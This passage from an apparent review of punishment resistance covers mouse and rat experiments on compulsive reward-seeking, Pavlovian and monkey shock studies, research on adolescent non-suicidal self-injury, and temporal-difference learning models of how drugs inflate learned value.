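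Neither lasting change affected how often the mice stimulated themselves when there were no shocks, so the connection seems to affect how a mouse responds to a conflict between reward and pain rather than how much it generally wants the reward.

*Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* links changes at the same connection to resistance to punishment in mice taking cocaine, so the mechanism is probably not limited to laser stimulation. But it may not be the usual mechanism in addiction. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher contrasts the Geneva results with other evidence from animals and people, suggesting that habit takes over as the prefrontal cortex loses control. In the Geneva mice, the cortex's influence grew. The review suggests that the disagreement may come partly from treating seeking a drug and taking it as the same behaviour.

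### Do persisting animals feel less pain?

A difference in how much the shock hurts does not seem to explain why punishment stops some animals and not others. Pascoli and colleagues dipped the tails of mice in hot water and found that mice resistant to punishment and mice sensitive to it pulled their tails out equally fast. Quieting the orbitofrontal cortex did not change this reaction, even in the nine mice that it had made sensitive to punishment. In *Hypodopaminergic state of the nigrostriatal pathway drives compulsive alcohol use*, researchers suppressed dopamine cells that supply part of the dorsal striatum in rats that had stopped seeking alcohol under punishment. The rats gradually became more persistent, but their sensitivity to the shock did not change.

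The tail test measures a reflex. Corder's mice kept the same kind of reflex after pain had lost most of its unpleasantness for them, so a normal reflex doesn't show that the shock bothers the mice that persist as much as it bothers the others.

Some newer evidence suggests that the shock may bother persisting animals less. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, studied mice that stimulated their own dopamine cells with light. They recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps to trigger freezing and flight, and found that it responded less to the shock in persisting mice than in sensitive ones. Suppressing the region made sensitive mice persist, and activating it made persisting mice stimulate themselves less.

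If the shock produces a weaker defensive response in these mice, their protection is weakened as well as outweighed by the reward. But the persisting mice had taken more shocks, so they may have got used to them. Each shock came at the same time as the laser, which may have dulled the response. And activating a region that triggers freezing and flight might interrupt any activity, including pressing for a reward. The experiment shows that a weak defensive response can make a mouse persist, but not that this is why most persisting mice do so.

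### Do they value the reward more?

An animal that feels the pain normally might still resist punishment because it wants the reward more than others do, but the evidence for this is mixed. Before any shocks, Pascoli and colleagues measured motivation by raising the number of presses required for each reward until the mouse gave up. Mice that later resisted punishment gave up at about the same point as those that later stopped, whether the reward was light or cocaine. Yang and colleagues found the same for light. But Pelloux, Everitt and Dickinson (2007) found that resistant rats taking cocaine were more motivated, so the explanation may hold for some animals and drugs.

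The Geneva mice did differ in one way before the shocks. By the end of training, but not at the start, the future resisters pressed more often than the others during the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it, when pressing had no effect. They may have become more impulsive with training, which is a different problem from wanting the reward more.

The strength of a reward still seems to affect how many animals persist. More mice persisted for light than for cocaine, and more for cocaine than for sugar. But measuring how hard each mouse will work for the reward does not predict which mice will persist.

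### Do they know what causes the pain?

An animal can fear pain and still fail to learn that its own action causes it. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation against the other two. The researchers trained 48 hungry rats to press two levers for food. Pressing one lever then sometimes also set off a ten-second tone or flashing light that ended in a shock. The other lever set off a harmless signal. Fifteen rats learned to press the punished lever much less and kept using the safe one, but the other 33 did not.

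Both groups cut their pressing about equally while the warning was on, which suggests that the 33 rats feared it as much as the others did and had not felt less pain. The 33 rats had not worked harder for food before the shocks began, either. Once the shocks began, they pressed both levers slightly less, including the safe one. Rats that expected shocks whatever they did might well do this, but rats that accepted shocks to get food would have no reason to. The researchers concluded that most of these rats had probably not connected the shocks with the lever, though some might have made the connection and been unable to act on it.

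These rats fit none of the three kinds of override well. Their pain and fear were intact, and no stronger motive seems to have overridden them. The rats had learned to fear the warning but not the lever, much as the poisoned rats in early bait trials learned to avoid a food but not the poison in it.

The explanation is less convincing for the Geneva mice. They were shocked with every third reward, after a clear warning. That connection is much easier to learn than one between pressing a lever and an occasional shock ten seconds later. The rat experiment does show that resistance to punishment doesn't prove addiction, because two-thirds of the rats persisted without ever having had a drug.

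### Telling people what is hurting them

People can report what they believe about the cause of a punishment. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 135 people played a computer game, clicking on two planets to earn points. Each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After a while, clicks on one planet also had a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship, which stole a fifth of the player's points. Forty-three people learned to avoid that planet and 92 did not. The two groups disliked the thefts equally, and both knew which type of ship was dangerous. The 92 even valued the rewards slightly less. They had failed to learn that their own clicks attracted the ship.

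In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues let people play three rounds with pirates, then told them which planet was attracting the pirates. Players had to pass a short test on this before continuing. Of the 404 people across three experiments, 104 had already learned to avoid the planet, 191 began to avoid it once they knew, and 109 largely carried on as before. Some of the 109 still blamed the safe planet afterwards, but many others had corrected their beliefs without changing what they did.

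A few players may have had a reason to ignore the explanation. On average, a click on the dangerous planet gained a player 50 points and lost them 4% (0.2 × 0.2) of their total. If we leave out the shield that players could sometimes buy, clicking raised a player's expected total whenever they had fewer than 1,250 points. Among players who faced these odds, those who later ignored the explanation had gained an average of 272 points in the round before it, while those who later followed it had lost an average of 315. But this difference accounted for only about 5% of the variation between the groups.

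People learned better from frequent punishment than from severe punishment. In one of the experiments, clicking on a planet in a game gave some players a 10% chance of losing 40% of their points, and others a 40% chance of losing 10%. The average loss per click was the same, but the players with frequent small losses avoided the planet more. If this also holds outside the game, people may learn little about the danger of a drug that rarely causes a disaster, however bad the disaster is.

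These differences between people seem to last. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025) found the same three groups among 267 people from 24 countries. When 128 of them were retested six months later, their original group predicted how they learned and chose.

The human experiments show that a person can dislike a penalty, know what causes it, and still continue, even without a drug or a strong craving. They do not show anyone overriding an inherited protection, because the penalty was losing points in a game rather than pain.

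### Why nearly identical mice divide

According to Medical Xpress, the mice in the 2018 Geneva experiment were genetically identical. They had stimulated themselves about equally often before the shocks began, yet some persisted despite the shocks and others stopped. When the researchers retested 26 mice over two months, those that had persisted at first generally still did, with a correlation of 0.88 between the first and last rounds.

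The senior researcher, Christian Lüscher, said his group did not yet know why the mice differed. Small differences in their lives may have changed how their genes worked. Nature News suggests that the circuits leading to the dorsal striatum may have differed from the start.

A small difference between mice could be enough to make some stop and others continue. Suppose a stimulation has value *v* to a mouse and a shock has value −*p*. With a shock at every third stimulation, three stimulations have a total value of 3*v* − *p*, so the mouse should continue if 3*v* is greater than *p* and otherwise stop. If *v* is 10 for two mice, and *p* is 29 for one and 31 for the other, the first will continue and the second will stop. Their sensitivity to pain differs by only about 7%, which a small experiment could easily miss. This would explain why mice can behave in opposite ways even when tests of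 pain and motivation find no difference between them. If this explanation is right, a slightly stronger shock should stop some of the mice that persisted, and a slightly weaker one should lead some of those that stopped to start again.

The mice's own choices may then widen the gap, because a mouse that persists gets more stimulation and more experience of shocks followed by reward. The Geneva group could identify the persisting mice only by punishing them, so comparing their brains afterwards with those of the mice that stopped can't show how much of the difference was there before.

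Even if genes matter, they may only change the odds that punishment stops an animal, so genetically identical animals can respond to it differently. Eid, Pullmann and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Heritability of Aversive Learning Influences on Cocaine-Seeking and Punishment Resistance*, had rats from several inbred strains press for food that was followed by increasingly strong shocks. The strains differed considerably in how strong a shock they would accept.

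Eid and colleagues also studied a punishment that comes from the drug itself. Cocaine makes many rats feel bad 15 to 30 minutes after a dose, and some become reluctant to run down a corridor to get more. The offspring of reluctant rats tended to be reluctant too, though genes may not be the cause. But a strain's reluctance to seek cocaine did not predict how much shock it would accept for food. So a rat can learn readily from one unpleasant consequence and still be slow to give up a reward because of another.

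## How can pain come to be sought rather than avoided?

A mouse that keeps pressing a lever despite shocks puts up with the pain to get a reward. In other cases, pain seems to attract animals or people, but few of them seem to want it for its own sake. Dogs in Ivan Pavlov's laboratory smacked their lips when a strong electric current passed through their skin because they expected food. Monkeys went on pressing a lever for months when all it gave them was a shock, probably because they had misjudged what their pressing did. Some people, mostly young, deliberately injure themselves when distressed, and most of them want relief from a feeling that is harder to bear than the pain.

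### Shock as a signal for food

Dogs salivate from birth when food is in their mouths, but they have to learn to salivate at the ticking of a metronome. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes a dog that had repeatedly heard a metronome just before getting food. Nine seconds after the ticking began, the dog started to salivate. It also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. Pavlov called a learned response of this kind a *conditioned reflex*.

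Dr Erofeeva, a researcher in his laboratory, used a strong electric current to the skin in place of the metronome. A dog normally struggles violently to escape such a current, but once the current had become a signal for food, the dog showed no defensive reaction. It turned its head towards the food, smacked its lips and salivated profusely. The laboratory got similar results when the signal was a small wound to the skin.

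The dogs held still, and their pulse and breathing did not change appreciably, although Pavlov reported that both always changed markedly when a painful stimulus was not a signal for food. He thought that the nervous impulse now went instead to the part of the brain that controls feeding.

If he was right, learning had weakened the protection, because the current no longer set off the defence. Olds's rats, by contrast, stopped crossing the electrified grid once the shock was strong enough. But Erofeeva's result is hard to classify, because the current always signalled food, and the dogs may also have got used to it. Researchers could give the dogs the current many times without food and watch whether they began to struggle again, which would help show whether they had lost the defence or were suppressing it.

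Pavlov noted that a painful stimulus could become a signal for food only if the feeding reflex was stronger than the defensive one. He thought this was usually true for minor skin damage, because dogs fighting over food often get skin wounds and seem to ignore them. But the training failed when the electric current went through skin directly over bone. Pavlov concluded that injury to bone signals a much greater danger, and that nerve impulses from it could not form even a temporary connection with the feeding part of the brain.

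This rule is partly circular, because the clearest sign that one reflex is stronger is that it overrides the other. But the rule does predict something about hunger. Pavlov found that recently fed dogs learned signals for food slowly or not at all, so an electric current that a hungry dog comes to welcome should still make a recently fed dog struggle.

Erofeeva's dogs accepted the shocks but did not seek them. The experimenter decided when to apply the current, and the dogs could do nothing to get more of it.

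### Monkeys that kept shocking themselves

In the 1960s, several researchers found that animals would keep responding when the only result was a shock. In *Modulation of Elicited Behavior by a Fixed-Interval Schedule of Electric Shock Presentation*, Morse, Mead and Kelleher (1967) first gave squirrel monkeys a shock every 60 seconds, whatever they did. The monkeys responded most just after each shock, apparently as a direct reaction to it. The researchers then let a response also bring on the shock once 30 seconds had passed. The monkeys gradually came to respond most just before each shock, and they produced most of the shocks themselves. They kept this up for several months but responded little when the researchers left the shocks out.

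A monkey that did nothing in this experiment would still have got a shock every minute. With a method James McKearney used in 1968, monkeys could eventually have avoided all shocks by doing nothing. Barrett and Spealman describe using this method in *Behavior simultaneously maintained by both presentation and termination of noxious stimuli* (1978). For about two weeks, shocks came every five seconds unless the monkey pressed a lever, and each press postponed them by 25 seconds. For about the next two weeks, pressing still postponed these shocks but also occasionally produced one. The researchers then turned off the shocks that pressing had postponed, so the only shocks left were those produced by pressing. The monkeys kept pressing. Larry Byrd reported in 1969 that cats would also keep responding for shocks.

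Barrett and Spealman later gave two of these monkeys a second lever. Pressing the first lever still produced a shock to the tail about once every three minutes. Pressing the second could switch off the shocks for one minute. Both monkeys pressed both levers. One pressed the shock lever about once a second, roughly 175 times for every shock, and the second lever about half as often. When the researchers swapped the levers' functions, the monkeys adjusted their pressing to match.

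The monkeys were therefore causing the shocks while also working for a break from them. They pressed the shock lever more as the shocks got stronger, and pressed slowly and irregularly when the current was zero. Barrett and Spealman concluded that researchers can't classify a shock as a reward or a punishment from its physical properties alone, because its effect depends on the circumstances.

Monkeys sometimes keep pressing when it gives them electric shocks, but this doesn't show that they want the shocks. In *Preference for Less Frequent Shock Under Fixed-Interval Schedules of Electric-Shock Presentation*, Pitts and Malagodi (1991) let two monkeys switch between a schedule in which pressing produced a shock every two minutes and one in which it produced a shock every six minutes. Both clearly preferred the six-minute schedule. Animals that found shocks rewarding should have chosen more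 of them, so Pitts and Malagodi doubted that the shocks were a reward.

A better explanation is that the shocks punished the monkeys for pausing. In Barrett and Spealman's experiment, a shock became ready at an unpredictable moment, after three minutes on average, and the next press delivered it. The longer a monkey paused, the more likely its next press was to bring a shock. The chance was roughly 1 − *e*^(−*t*/180) after a pause of *t* seconds, or about 0.6% after one second and 28% after a minute.

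A monkey that pressed quickly would therefore get a shock on very few of its presses, while one that had paused for a minute would get a shock on its next press more than a quarter of the time. This difference could easily teach a monkey to keep pressing, even though pressing quickly did not reduce the number of shocks. A monkey would get about 20 an hour by pressing once a second and about 17 by pressing once a minute.

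Galbicka and Platt tested this explanation in 1984 in *Interresponse-Time Punishment*. Their squirrel monkeys could postpone shocks by pressing, but a press could also produce a shock. In some conditions, the chance of that shock depended on how long the monkey had just paused. In others, it depended on the pause five back, so the monkey got shocks as often but could not make its next press safer by pressing sooner. The monkeys pressed faster when the chance of shock depended on the latest pause. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, which reproduces part of the paper's summary, this was also the only arrangement in which they kept pressing once they could no longer postpone shocks.

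Their training had also given many of these monkeys a reason to press. At first, a monkey that stopped pressing got a shock within seconds. When the rule changed, long pauses still tended to end in a shock, and a monkey that never stopped for long could not discover that stopping altogether was safe. This could explain why stronger shocks made the monkeys press more, since they had more to fear from pausing. But training in postponing shocks may not be necessary, because Morse and colleagues began with monkeys that were simply reacting to shocks.

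The monkeys apparently felt pain normally, and they used it to guide their behaviour. They seem to have learned the wrong cause for their shocks, like the rats that feared a warning but did not connect it with the lever they were pressing.

### Self-injury in adolescence

People who injure themselves usually know that they are causing the pain, so a mistake like the monkeys' can't explain their behaviour. *Non-suicidal self-injury* is deliberate damage to one's own body tissue without the intention to die. *The mediating role of cognitive flexibility* cites a meta-analysis of data from 1989 to 2018 that estimated that 22.1% of children and adolescents had injured themselves at some time and 19.5% had done so in the past year.

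Estimates of how common self-injury is vary greatly with the survey method. *Exploring the cessation process from adolescence to young adulthood* gives around 17% for adolescents in the general population, but 30–40% for surveys that use a checklist. A checklist may remind people of acts they would not otherwise have counted as self-injury, so the higher figures probably include more people who did something minor once or twice.

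Andreatta, Banaschewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Relief and blunted defensive conditioned responses in girls with non-suicidal self-injury behaviors* that self-injury typically starts at around age 12 and becomes more common between 14 and 16. *The Relationship Between Self-Control and Non-Suicidal Self-Injury in Adolescent Psychiatric Outpatients* cites a study of 1,943 adolescents over 15 years, which found that self-injury peaked at about 15 and declined by early adulthood. Many people who injure themselves as teenagers evidently stop, or do it much less, as they get older.

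The difference in self-injury rates between adolescent girls and boys varies by region. Moloney, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Sex Differences in the Global Prevalence of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury in Adolescents*, combined 38 studies with 266,491 participants. Self-injury was twice as common among girls as among boys in North America and Europe, but not in Asia, where more boys reported it than elsewhere. Inherited sex differences alone are unlikely to explain this pattern.

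People who self-injure are not trying to die when they do it, but they have a higher risk of later suicidal behaviour and of continuing problems with anxiety and depression. Self-injury is therefore a reason to offer help even when the injuries are slight.

### Why people do it

In 2004 Matthew Nock and Mitchell Prinstein proposed four functions of self-injury, based on two distinctions. The reward may come from a change in the person's own feelings or in how others behave, and it may be gaining something wanted or getting rid of something unwanted. Someone may injure themselves to stop a painful emotion, or to feel something when they are numb. They may also do it to get out of a situation they can't cope with, or to let other people know how bad things are. One person can have several of these reasons at once.

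People seem to seek pain most often to get rid of something unpleasant. *Salivary beta-endorphin in nonsuicidal self-injury* notes that people who self-injure say their main motive is to reduce negative feelings and tension. Their reports don't fit the idea that they mostly want attention.

People who injure themselves don't always plan it. Izadi-Mazidi, Yaghubi and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Functions of Non-Suicidal Self-Injury*, gave 646 high-school students in Iran a questionnaire about the functions of self-injury. Of the 178 who had injured themselves in the past year, about 39% reported doing so impulsively.

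People may not remember their moods accurately weeks later, so researchers also ask them to report their feelings several times a day, usually on a phone. *Non-suicidal self-injury in adolescents* summarises these studies, which found that intense, agitated emotions typically come before self-injury. Afterwards, people report less of these emotions and some relief.

This fits the idea that self-injury brings relief, but doesn't prove it. If people injure themselves when they feel worst, many would probably feel somewhat better an hour later anyway. A fairer test would compare these occasions with others when the same person felt just as bad but did not injure themselves. Whether self-injury actually causes the relief may matter less for learning, because someone whose distress was about to ease may still credit the self-injury and so be more likely to do it next time.

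### Relief when pain ends

The relief may come partly from the pain stopping. When pain ends, people often briefly feel better than they did before it started.

Joseph Franklin and colleagues looked for this relief in adolescents who self-injure by measuring how hard they blinked at a sudden loud noise. People blink harder when they feel bad and less hard when they feel good, so blink strength gives some indication of their mood without them having to describe it. Andreatta and colleagues report that the adolescents' blinks were markedly weaker six seconds after a painful electric pulse ended, and take this as evidence that these adolescents are especially sensitive to relief.

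Other evidence for such a difference is weaker. *Offset Analgesia and Onset Hyperalgesia* compared how much pain fell in women who self-injure and in healthy women when a painful stimulus eased. The extra fall was 0.63 points larger in the women who self-injure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups did differ when the stimulus got stronger, with pain rising less in the women who self-injure. The experiment measured how much pain the women felt, not how pleasant they found its easing, so it doesn't directly contradict Franklin's result.

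According to the *opponent-process theory*, relief occurs because pain sets off a second process in the brain that counteracts it and that builds up and fades more slowly than the pain. If the pain has a strength of 10 and the opposing process a strength of 3, the person feels 7 units of unpleasantness while the pain lasts. When the pain stops, the opposing process continues for a while, and the person feels 3 units of relief.

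The theory also predicts that the opposing process gets stronger with repetition. If it rose, for illustration, from 3 to 6, the same injury would feel less unpleasant and bring more relief, so the person would find it harder to stop. If the theory is right, a response that normally helps someone recover from pain could gradually weaken the protection that pain provides. It is difficult to test in people whether this happens with self-injury.

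People can also learn from the relief that follows pain. Andreatta and colleagues describe experiments in which healthy adults saw a coloured shape shortly after a painful stimulus. The shape took on positive associations, and people later blinked less hard when they saw it. Rats learn in a similar way, but not if the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, is damaged or loses its dopamine supply.

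This is consistent with what Pavlov's colleague Krestovnikov found, though the two may seem to conflict at first. He put acid in a dog's mouth and let the dog smell vanilla a few seconds later. After 427 repetitions, the dog still did not react to the smell as it did to acid. Krestovnikov was testing whether the smell had become a warning of acid. A smell that always comes as something unpleasant is ending would be a poor warning, but it could well become a sign of relief.

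Self-injury may combine this kind of learning with the kind in Erofeeva's experiment. Her dogs learned that food followed a shock, and a person may learn that relief follows pain. But the pain itself helps to produce the relief, whereas an experimenter had to supply the food.

### The opioid hypothesis

When pain eases, the body releases its own morphine-like chemicals, called *endogenous opioids*, which dull pain and can also improve mood. Some researchers think that people who self-injure have a shortage of these chemicals and that injury temporarily corrects it.

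The evidence so far is limited. *Psychological, social, and neurobiological correlates of non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behavior* describes a comparison of 49 adolescents who self-injured with 39 who did not. The self-injuring group had lower blood levels of one opioid, beta-endorphin, but similar levels of another, met-enkephalin. A second study also found lower beta-endorphin. However, among 53 adolescents in treatment whom researchers followed for a year, beta-endorphin levels were unrelated to changes in how often they injured themselves or how sensitive they were to pain.

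The lower beta-endorphin levels may be linked more to depression than to self-injury. In the first study, adolescents who were more depressed had lower levels, and in the year-long study, those who started with higher levels became less depressed. Levels in the blood may also differ from levels in the brain.

The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the finding that adolescents who self-injure tend to feel less pain than others. Opioids reduce pain, so people with too little of them should feel more. Their opioid receptors could have become more sensitive to compensate, but measurements of beta-endorphin in the blood can't show this. The studies provide some evidence of a difference in opioid levels, but little evidence that people injure themselves to correct it.

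### Benefits and barriers

If the end of pain brings relief to almost everyone, why do most distressed people never injure themselves? In 2018 Jill Hooley and Joseph Franklin proposed an answer, the benefits and barriers model. In their view, most people would feel better after self-injury, at least briefly, but several barriers stop them from trying it or doing it again. These include pain, aversion to blood and wounds, thinking too well of oneself to want to do oneself harm, and knowing that other people would disapprove.

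According to *Augmented pain inhibition and higher integration of pain modulatory brain networks*, the model implies that people who self-injure differ from others mainly in having lower barriers to self-injury, not in benefiting more from it. The paper concludes that treatment should focus on the barriers.

Great distress could outweigh pain and aversion of ordinary strength, but less distress may be enough if these are already weakened. Hooley and Franklin's model emphasises the second possibility, though both could apply to the same person.

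Brain imaging gives some support to the idea of lower aversion. *Decreased Amygdalar Activation to NSSI-Stimuli in People Who Engage in NSSI*, a pilot study, found that people who self-injure had less activity in the amygdala when they saw things associated with self-injury. The amygdala is involved in emotion, so they may have found these things less disturbing. But familiarity could also reduce amygdala activity, and the study can't show whether their aversion was low before they first injured themselves.

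Self-criticism may also weaken the barriers to self-injury. In *Pain sensitivity as a state marker and predictor for adolescent non-suicidal self-injury*, Kao, Mürner-Lavanchy and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which people who were more self-critical, or who injured themselves as a punishment, were less sensitive to pain. Someone who believes they deserve to be hurt has one less reason to avoid pain, and the pain may be part of the purpose. This makes self-punishment the hardest case to explain by relief alone.

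The model's claim about benefits is more doubtful if Franklin's earlier result reflects unusually strong relief in adolescents who self-injure, because they would then differ from others in what they gain as well as in what holds them back. A small study in *Acute, Chronic, and Everyday Physical Pain in Borderline Personality Disorder* also suggests a difference in what people gain. Painful heat produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens in 20 people with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves self-injury, than in 23 people without it. The researchers suggested that the heat might have been rewarding. But the nucleus accumbens also responds to things that are merely important or surprising, so its activity doesn't show that anyone enjoyed the heat.

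### Are people who self-injure less sensitive to pain?

People who self-injure are, on average, less sensitive to pain than people who don't. *Advancing a temporal framework for understanding the biology of nonsuicidal self-injury* reports that a 2016 meta-analysis by Julian Koenig and colleagues covered 32 studies of pain in people who harm themselves. They needed a stronger stimulus before they felt pain, were willing to put up with more, and rated the same stimulus as less painful.

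These are averages, and the difference doesn't show up in every group. In the experiment by Andreatta and colleagues, 28 girls who self-injured rated a painful electric pulse at 6.25 out of 10, and 27 other girls rated it at 6.65. Similar ratings are not surprising, because the researchers had adjusted the pulse to each girl's pain threshold. But the girls who self-injured also did not need a significantly stronger current.

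Laboratory tests also can't show how much pain people feel when they injure themselves in distress. *The Impact of Emotional Arousal on Physical Pain and Numbness* asked people about individual episodes and found little support for the idea that agitation numbs the pain, as it sometimes does in an accident or a fight. Being more agitated than usual beforehand did not predict how much pain they felt. When they had been more quietly low than usual, they felt more pain. These ratings came from memory, but they suggest that many people who self-injure do feel pain, and that distress does not simply block it.

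Reduced sensitivity to pain removes a barrier to self-injury, but it may also remove part of the benefit. If relief depends on pain ending, someone who feels almost no pain should get little relief. Kao and colleagues suggest that some people may stop injuring themselves for this reason. People may therefore be most at risk when pain no longer deters them but its ending still brings relief.

Researchers disagree about whether the reduced sensitivity comes before the self-injury or results from it. According to the *pain analgesia hypothesis*, some people feel less pain to begin with, so they are less reluctant to injure themselves. According to the *habituation hypothesis*, they start with normal sensitivity and lose some of it through repeated injury. Learning would have weakened an inherited protection only if the habituation hypothesis is right. Otherwise, the protection would have been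 weaker from the start, though much less so than in Tanya and others born without pain.

Kao and colleagues followed 66 adolescents in treatment for self-injury for a year. At the start and end of the year, each adolescent put a hand on a slowly warming plate and reported when the heat first hurt and when it became unbearable. The temperature at which the heat first hurt did not predict how often they injured themselves a year later. Those who could initially tolerate more heat were, if anything, less likely to be injuring themselves by then, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. This is some evidence against the idea that low sensitivity to pain keeps self-injury going.

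Pain sensitivity and self-injury changed together to some extent. Adolescents whose pain threshold had risen by one standard deviation over the year reported about twice as many days of self-injury in the final month, after allowing for how often they had injured themselves at the start. Self-injury may dull pain, duller pain may make self-injury easier, or something else, such as stress, may affect both. In the reverse analysis, the change in self-injury did not predict later pain threshold. An earlier, smaller study found no link between changes in pain threshold and self-injury, so the relationship is still uncertain.

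Most of the adolescents received therapy during the year. By the end, they were on average less depressed and injured themselves on fewer days. The study had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to therapy.

It also can't show which came first, because its participants had already been injuring themselves for about two years on average when the study began. To find out, researchers would have to test children's sensitivity to pain before the usual age of onset and then follow them through adolescence. If about a fifth later injured themselves, as the surveys suggest, a group of 500 ten-year-olds would include about 100 who did.

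## How can learned value outgrow a fixed inherited penalty?

Genes largely determine how much a shock hurts an animal, while experience determines how much reward the animal expects for enduring it. If the expected reward kept growing while the pain stayed the same, the animal would eventually accept the shock to get the reward. With ordinary rewards, the expectation stops rising once it matches what the animal gets. Drugs may remove that limit, and several mathematical models describe how they could.

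### Why ordinary value stops rising

Prediction error is easy to calculate when a reward comes straight after an action, but an animal often has to act well before it gets anything. *Temporal-difference learning*, a method from machine learning, deals with this by comparing the animal's estimates from one moment to the next. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, gives the error, δ, as

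δ = γ^*t* × (*R* + *V*₂) − *V*₁

Here *V*₁ is the learned value of the situation the animal leaves, *V*₂ is the value of the one it enters, and *R* is the reward it gets on arrival. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and *t* is how long the animal had to wait, so a longer wait makes the reward worth less. The animal then corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the error. This fraction is the learning rate, α:

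new *V*₁ = *V*₁ + α × δ

Value spreads backwards in this way. If γ is 0.9 and each step takes one unit of time, a reward of 1 eventually gives the situation one step before it a value of 0.9, and the situation two steps before it a value of 0.81.

If we ignore the delay and anything that happens after the reward, the error is *R* − *V*, so learning slows to a stop as the value *V* approaches the reward *R*. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the value is 0.1 after the first trial, 0.19 after the second and 0.65 after the tenth. It keeps getting closer to 1 but never passes it. If the animal also has to accept a fixed pain of 2, which it subtracts when it chooses, the learned value can never outweigh the pain.

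The firing of dopamine cells largely matches this error. It rises when a reward is better than expected, falls when it is worse, and hardly changes when it is as expected. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, tested whether a brief burst of dopamine-cell firing is enough to make an animal learn. When a mouse poked its nose into one of two ports, its dopamine cells got a 200-millisecond pulse of light, about as long as the natural burst. Mice learned to use that port if most of the targeted cells responded to light, but not if few or none did.

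### A surplus that prediction cannot cancel

Redish proposed that a drug such as cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the animal has predicted it. In the simplified form, the error becomes

δ = max(*R* − *V* + *D*, *D*)

where *D* is the surplus from the drug and "max" means the larger of the two quantities. While the drug is still better than expected, the first quantity is larger. Once *V* has passed *R*, the error stays at *D* and never reaches zero.

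Suppose the surplus is 0.1 and everything else is as before. The value passes 1 after 23 trials. It then rises by 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, each trial, and after 100 more trials it passes 2 and the animal accepts the pain. The pain still subtracts 2 from every choice, but the learned value is now larger than that. A pain of 3 would still stop the animal.

The animal has to take most of these doses before the pain begins. If every dose hurt from the start, the animal would soon avoid the lever and the learned value would never build up. This fits the finding that rats' cocaine seeking became compulsive only after prolonged use.

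Other predictions of the model have held up less well. The more of a drug an animal takes, the more it should value the drug relative to other rewards. In Redish's simulations, a surplus of only 0.025 produced this effect over several hundred choices. But the rats that Lenoir and colleagues studied still preferred sweet water to cocaine after their daily cocaine intake had nearly quadrupled. And the Geneva mice that later put up with shocks had not worked harder for light or cocaine beforehand, though they should have if they had come to value it more.

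Redish thought it highly unlikely that value grows without limit, because the brain adapts to cocaine. He also simulated a version in which each dose reduced the effect of the next by 1%. In the example above, the value would then level off at about 1.7, and a pain of 2 would always outweigh it. With a surplus of 0.2, the value would eventually outweigh the pain and level off at about 2.6. A limit on value therefore doesn't rule out an override, but whether one happens depends on the size of the surplus and how quickly the brain adapts, both of which may well differ between animals.

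A more serious problem is that the drug's value keeps growing only because of the "max" in the formula. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, point out that without it the value soon becomes stable. In the example it would settle at 1.1, the reward plus the surplus. The "max" also means that a punishment after the drug, however bad, can't push the error below *D*, so the value of taking the drug keeps rising. Dezfouli and colleagues doubt that this is true of real animals. Cocaine's unpleasant after-effects make some rats reluctant to seek it, so rats do seem to learn from what follows the drug.

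### Can another signal block learning about a drug?

Redish's model also predicts that a drug with a surplus should not show *blocking*, a standard effect in animal learning. In a blocking experiment, rats first learn that a tone comes with food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, with the same food. The rats learn little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. A drug with a surplus always leaves an error, so a light that comes with it should acquire value even if a tone already predicts the drug.

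Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007, as Dezfouli and colleagues describe. One group of rats gave themselves cocaine with a tone, and another group did so without a signal. Both groups then got cocaine with the tone and a light together. Afterwards the light was rewarding to the second group but not to the first, so the first group's earlier training with the tone had blocked them from learning to value the light.

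This result contradicts Redish's prediction, but it may not rule out a small surplus. In the example, the error on the first trial with the light would be 0.1 for rats that had fully learned about the tone, and 1.1 for rats that had no signal to predict the drug. So even with a surplus, the light should gain value much more slowly in the first group, and a short experiment could miss the gain. Running many more trials with the tone and light together would be a better test, because in Redish's model the light's value should keep rising.

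A similar experiment with nicotine supported Redish's view. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* describes 134 rats that received either food or nicotine, with one signal for ten days and then with two signals together for four. Among the rats that got food, those with a blocked second signal made 59% of their presses on the lever that produced it, compared with 69% for those with an unblocked one. The rats that got nicotine showed no significant difference. This is fairly weak evidence, because the effect was modest even with food and an experiment can easily miss a modest effect.

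Brain stimulation raises the same question. Shizgal describes the view that each pulse of current acts as a prediction error, so the rat has a "hallucination of value." Rats still choose stronger currents after long experience. They would have no reason to do so if nothing cancelled these errors, because the learned values of strong and weak currents would both eventually reach the highest value the brain can store.

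Shizgal suggests a way round this. The current seems to excite dopamine cells through other cells, so a signal of what the rat expects could inhibit the dopamine cells and cancel the error. The error should be harder to cancel when light acts on the dopamine cells directly. That could be why more of the Geneva mice accepted shocks for light than for cocaine, although light and cocaine differ in many other ways.

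### A baseline that rises with use

Dezfouli and colleagues kept Redish's surplus but measured rewards against a baseline, *B*:

δ = max(*R* − *V* + *D*, *D*) − *B*

The baseline, *B*, is the average reward the animal has been getting plus an extra amount that grows slowly with each dose. The drug's value stops rising once *B* is as large as *D*. A drug that the animal fully predicts then produces no prediction error, so a tone that already predicts the drug can block learning about a light added later, as it did in the cocaine experiment.

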